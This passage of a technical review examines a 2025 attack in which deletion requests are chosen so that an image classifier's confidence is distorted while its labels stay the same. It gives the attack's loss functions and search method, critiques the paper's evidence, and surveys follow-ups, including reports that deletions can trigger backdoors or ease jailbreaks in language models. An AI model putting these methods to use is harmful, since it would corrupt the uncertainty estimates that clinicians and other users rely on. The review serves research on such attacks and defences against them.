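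Coverage stayed near 95% in every row because the researchers computed the threshold after unlearning, so we can't tell from these figures what happens if a developer keeps the threshold from before. The random-label model needed very large prediction sets to reach 95%, so it often gave the true label a low probability. With the old threshold, its coverage would probably have fallen well below 95%.

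Deletion may also weaken a developer's existing defences. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that unlearning can make models more vulnerable to altered inputs, especially models trained to resist them. If adversarial training protects confidence scores, as Ledda and colleagues argue, a series of deletions could gradually weaken that protection. For language models, *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes how a rapid stream of deletion requests can force so many updates that the model loses abilities far beyond the data it was supposed to forget.

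## Choosing deletion requests to distort uncertainty

Earlier deletion attacks were meant to cause wrong labels or low accuracy. In 2025, Qian and colleagues designed one to change a model's confidence without changing the labels it predicts. Their attacker poses as an ordinary data provider and asks the developer to delete genuine training examples. The attacker alters no data at any stage and only chooses which examples to withdraw.

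As in Zhao and colleagues' attack on labels, each training example the attacker can target has a weight $w_t$, which is 1 if the example is to be deleted and 0 if it is to be kept. The attacker also picks the victims, which are the inputs on which the attack should change the model's confidence. Even with 20 examples to choose from, there are about a million possible forget sets.

### Closing the gap between the top two labels

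The paper gives a formula only for the underconfidence attack. The attacker minimises

$$\ell_1 = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \max\Bigl(\hat{p}_{\hat{y}_v}(x_v) - \max_{c \neq \hat{y}_v} \hat{p}_c(x_v),\; 0\Bigr),$$

where $\hat{y}_v$ is the label that the original model predicts for victim $x_v$, and the probabilities come from the unlearned model. As in the calibration attacks on images, the loss is the predicted label's lead over the runner-up, but here it can't fall below zero. The table gives the loss for one scan from the hospital example.

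| State of the prediction | Benign | Malignant | Inflamed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletions | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| After a successful attack | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Exact tie | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Label changed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

After the successful attack the model still predicts "benign", but a doctor who rechecks every scan below 70% confidence now has to recheck this one.

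The loss stops falling at a tie because the formula is written so that it can't go below zero. Otherwise the attacker could keep lowering it by making "malignant" more likely, and this would become an ordinary attack on accuracy. But the formula doesn't penalise a changed label either, so the last row has the same loss as the tie. In the calibration attacks on images, the attacker could discard any change that flipped the label, but an attacker who submits one batch of deletion requests can't take it back.

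Stopping at a tie also limits the damage to conformal sets. With the hospital's threshold, a label enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.25. The scan's set therefore grows from {benign} to {benign, malignant}, but still excludes "inflamed". The same group's earlier poisoning attack specified which labels to add, so it is better suited to producing large sets.

### Making low confidence look ordinary

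A confidence of 0.45 might arouse suspicion if it doesn't fit the pattern of the model's other uncertain predictions. Qian and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the victim's probabilities towards those of ordinary images on which the model tends to be underconfident. They find such images by their proximity, which measures how close an image lies to its $K$ nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation:

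$$G(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{N}_K(x)} \|F_H(x) - F_H(x_i)\|_2\Bigr).$$

Here $F_H$ is the output of a hidden layer. An average distance of 0.5 gives a proximity of 0.61, and one of 2 gives 0.14. On CIFAR-10, the researchers observed that confidence tended to be too low for images with high proximity and too high for images with low proximity.

For each victim, the attacker collects high-proximity images from held-out data with the same predicted label and averages the model's probabilities for them. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the victim's probabilities and this average, $r_v$:

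$$\ell_3 = \ell_1 + \lambda \sum_{v=1}^{V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat{p}(x_v) \,\|\, r_v\bigr).$$

Suppose the average is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The divergence is 0.092 for the original prediction in the table and 0.046 after the successful attack. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss after the attack is 0.10. A prediction that matched the average exactly would have a total loss of 0.30, because "benign" would still lead by 0.30, so the attacker prefers the larger drop in confidence. With $\lambda = 10$, the total loss after the attack is 0.51, while matching the average still gives 0.30, so the attacker does better to match the average. With a larger $\lambda$, the attacker accepts less damage to make the result look more natural.

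The paper doesn't show that this makes the attack harder to notice. Its experiments include no detector for unusual confidence scores, and no run without the second term.

### What the theorem says

Qian and colleagues support the link between proximity and confidence with a theorem about logistic regression, a linear model for two classes. It assumes $n$ training examples with $d$ normally distributed features each, and labels that really do follow a logistic model. Let $\Delta_p$ be the difference between a predicted probability $p$ above 0.5 and the actual frequency of that class among inputs with the same prediction. If $n$ and $d$ both grow while their ratio stays fixed and small, then

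$$\Delta_p \approx G_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad G_p > 0.$$

The model is overconfident at every such $p$, and less so when it has more training examples per feature.

Bai, Mei and colleagues had already published a nearly identical theorem in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) and explained the cause. The fitted weights differ slightly from the true ones in length and direction. Inputs with the same fitted logit therefore have true logits that vary and are closer to zero on average. A prediction of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20. If the true logits average 0.9 times that value and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the actual frequency is about 0.875.

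This is weak support for a claim about proximity, because the theorem depends on the total number of training examples, not on how many lie near a particular input. It doesn't explain the attack's effect either. Bai and colleagues ran a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 features, so $d/n$ was 0.05. Deleting 1% of the examples would raise it to 0.0505, and a gap of 0.025 between confidence and accuracy would grow by only 0.00025. The attack's effect must therefore come from which examples are deleted, not how many. The theorem also covers only models trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights that generally reduces this gap. Developers often use regularisation for neural networks.

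### Finding the forget set without trial runs

Running the unlearning method for every candidate forget set would be very expensive, so Qian and colleagues estimate the effect at the original parameters, $\theta^*$. For a small update, the change in the attacker's loss is approximately

$$\ell_3(\theta^u) - \ell_3(\theta^*) \approx \nabla\ell_3(\theta^*)^{\top}(\theta^u - \theta^*).$$

If unlearning changes the parameters by $-\tau\Psi$, where $\tau$ is the step size, the attacker chooses the weights $w_t$ to maximise the cosine of the angle between $\Psi$ and the gradient, much as the group's poisoning attack did to craft images:

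$$\max_{w}\; \frac{\nabla\ell_3(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\Psi}{\|\nabla\ell_3(\theta^*)\|\,\|\Psi\|}.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the attacker's loss has the gradient (1, 0), so the attacker wants to lower the first parameter. Three candidates for deletion have training-loss gradients of (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (1, 2). First-order unlearning adds the gradients of the deleted examples, multiplied by $\tau$, to the parameters. Deleting only the first candidate moves the parameters in a direction whose cosine with the attacker's desired direction, (−1, 0), is 0.89. Deleting the first two moves them by $(-4\tau, 0)$, which raises the cosine to 1. Deleting all three lowers it to 0.83.

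As in Zhao and colleagues' attack, the weights can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The attacker runs the search several times from random starting values. A request can't delete part of an image, so the final weights must be 0 or 1, but the paper doesn't describe the rounding.

With this shortcut, the attack no longer stops at a tie. At the original parameters, every victim's predicted label still has a lead, so the gradient points towards a smaller lead. The cosine measures only the direction of the update. How far the victims' confidence falls depends on how many examples the developer deletes and on the step size. A large enough update will carry some victims past the tie, and the published method has no step that prevents this.

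### Results on photographs

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 and first-order unlearning. It tested a combined attack, which raises some confidence scores and lowers others to maximize calibration error. The attacker presumably needs to know which predictions are wrong, as in the maximum miscalibration attack on images. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before any deletion, after random deletions and after the attack.

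| Uncertainty method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.100 / 0.100 / 0.338 | 0.204 / 0.209 / 0.431 | 0.139 / 0.191 / 0.353 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 / 0.115 / 0.287 | 0.204 / 0.207 / 0.391 | 0.153 / 0.151 / 0.255 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 / 0.107 / 0.313 | 0.199 / 0.198 / 0.363 | 0.229 / 0.240 / 0.291 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 / 0.138 / 0.242 | 0.215 / 0.206 / 0.293 | 0.157 / 0.199 / 0.347 |
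| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.139 / 0.138 / 0.278 | 0.199 / 0.212 / 0.301 | 0.178 / 0.212 / 0.345 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 / 0.097 / 0.206 | 0.209 / 0.206 / 0.282 | 0.157 / 0.143 / 0.190 |

Ensemble temperature scaling averages the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the accuracy observed at similar scores, using a step function that never decreases.

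The attack produced a higher ECE than random deletion in all 18 cases. Across the six methods, the ECE after the attack ranged from 0.206 to 0.338 on CIFAR-10, from 0.282 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.190 to 0.353 on ImageNet-100. Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE after the attack on all three datasets, perhaps because small shifts in the score don't change the output of a step function. Its result on ImageNet-100 is also the least certain, since its ECE was 0.047 higher after the attack than after random deletion, which is not much larger than the reported spread of about 0.02 on each figure.

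Qian and colleagues tested the underconfidence attack against three conformal methods on ISIC 2018, a collection of skin-lesion images. They describe the attack as highly effective but present the results only in a figure.

In the black-box tests, which are also reported in figures, the attacker picked the forget set using a substitute network and first-order unlearning. The same requests raised the ECE of networks with other designs. They also worked when the developer used second-order unlearning, one of three other approximate methods, or SISA. The SISA result matters most because it suggests that the attack works even when the developer deletes the examples exactly.

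For comparison, the researchers ran the group's earlier label-changing attack, which increased the uncertainty errors much less. They counted only predictions that kept their labels. This favours the new attack, because it leaves out the cases where the older one succeeded and probably changed confidence most. The paper doesn't report what share of labels the new attack preserved.

Adversarial training and adversarial poisoning both failed to stop the attack on CIFAR-10. This isn't surprising, because they prepare a model for altered images and this attack alters none. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about defences designed for deletion. Qian and colleagues propose no defence, and they didn't test the one from a 2023 study by Qian and colleagues, which looks for unusual gradients in replaced images.

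### Why the comparison with random deletion is incomplete

The researchers picked victims at random and let the attacker choose deletions from each victim's nearest neighbours in the training set, while the random baseline deleted examples from anywhere in the set. The gap between 0.100 and 0.338 therefore combines the effect of choosing examples well with the effect of deleting data close to the victim.

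The second effect could be large. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich) analyses linear regression after gradient ascent on one deleted example, $x_f$. The extra error on another example, $x_q$, compared with retraining, is roughly proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$. For vectors of length one, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one therefore gets about 81 times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.1. In experiments on image classifiers, the difference from retraining was also larger for examples closer to the deleted data. First-order deletion is a gradient ascent step, so deleting randomly chosen neighbours of a victim might already distort the model's confidence on the victim considerably. A baseline that deleted the same number of random neighbours would separate the two effects.

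The 2025 paper also doesn't give the number or percentage of training examples deleted, or the number of neighbours available per victim. The 2023 study reported success rates separately for requests covering 2% to 10% of the training data. The number of deletions determines who could carry out the attack. A patient might be able to withdraw five earlier scans of the same lesion, but could hardly withdraw 500 scans from other people. Whether existing guarantees apply also depends on this number. Scholten and Günnemann could certify about a third of their label sets against four changes to the training data, but none against hundreds.

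It is also unclear which predictions the ECE covers. Changing the model's confidence on a few victims would barely change the ECE of a whole test set, so a rise of 0.238 means either that the ECE was computed only on the victims or that the deletions affected many other predictions too.

The ECE figures from before the attack suggest a small sample. Temperature scaling should reduce the ECE, but on all three datasets it gave a higher ECE than plain softmax. Chance could explain this if there were few victims, because even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy in a bin of ten predictions at 90% confidence. Poorly fitted temperatures could also explain it.

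Three of the six methods depend on settings fitted to calibration data, and the paper doesn't report whether the researchers refitted them after the deletions. On ImageNet-100, random deletion raised the error of temperature scaling from 0.157 to 0.199, which an outdated temperature could explain. But the error of softmax, which has no such setting, rose even more, so the increase doesn't show whether the researchers refitted the temperature. Refitting might not help much if the distortion affects only the victims.

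The evidence supports the limited claim that an attacker who knows the model and can have the right neighbouring training examples deleted can make an image classifier's confidence much less accurate. The results for softmax, ensembles and dropout don't depend on outdated settings, and most of the increases are far larger than the reported variation. How much data the attack takes, and how often the labels stay the same, remain unknown.

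### Follow-ups in 2026

Nobody seems to have replicated the attack or published a defence against it by early December 2026. The six-page conference paper leaves the proof of its theorem to a full version. In April 2026, the publication list of Zhao, one of the paper's two lead authors, did not include a full version.

The nearest follow-up, from the same group, is *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its attack chooses deletions that make a language model give a wrong answer with a convincing chain of reasoning. Chen and colleagues keep the alignment idea but no longer divide by the lengths of the gradients. Each training example then contributes separately to the objective, so the attacker can score the examples one by one and request the deletion of the highest-scoring ones. This takes little enough computation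 to use on large models. Chen and colleagues say the method could also attack "reasoning uncertainties", but they measure its effect on the answers and the reasoning, not on the model's confidence.

Other work on malicious deletion has focused on different harms. Zhao's list includes LUSB, a 2026 benchmark that compares 16 types of attack and defence for language models and finds that deletions can activate hidden backdoors or make models easier to jailbreak. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attackers who delete their own records to learn about other people's. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), a review of the field from November, sorts the attacks into backdoors, controlled misbehaviour and privacy leaks, with no category for uncertainty.

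Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe what an attacker knows using two terms. A requester is adaptive if it can react to earlier model updates, and collective if it can use knowledge of the whole training set. They prove that both abilities can increase the harm. In their tests on image classifiers, deletions chosen by Shapley value, a measure of how much each example contributes to performance, did clearly more damage than random ones. They measured error rates, but their definitions apply to any numerical property of a model, including its calibration error.

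In these terms, Qian and colleagues' white-box attacker is collective but not adaptive, because it chooses every request in advance using the original model. An adaptive attacker could withdraw a few examples, query the victim's new confidence and continue only while the predicted label stays the same. This would restore the rule of stopping at a tie, which the gradient shortcut removed. It would also make the attack more dangerous in practice, but only if the developer processed requests in small batches.

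Some existing methods might limit the attack. Dolgova and Stich, for example, propose training a small model on the remaining neighbours of the deleted data and using its predictions to guide the unlearning. On CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned model much closer to a retrained one near the deleted examples. The method would limit the attacker to the damage possible under exact retraining, though the SISA result suggests that some damage is possible even then.

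A developer could also compare the model's confidence on held-out images close to the deleted ones before and after unlearning, since the distortion should be greatest on those images. A drop wouldn't prove an attack, because some privacy methods lower confidence on purpose. In *Inducing Uncertainty for Test-Time Privacy*, Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues change a model's parameters to make it as uncertain as possible about chosen data, so that nobody can use its confident predictions to harm the people concerned.

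The survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) points to differential privacy as protection against adaptive requests. This technique adds randomness to training so that no single example can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy setting, not a perturbation budget. For $k$ deletions, the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five deletions can raise the chance of a badly distorted score by a factor of at most 1.65, but for fifty deletions the limit is 148, which offers almost no protection.
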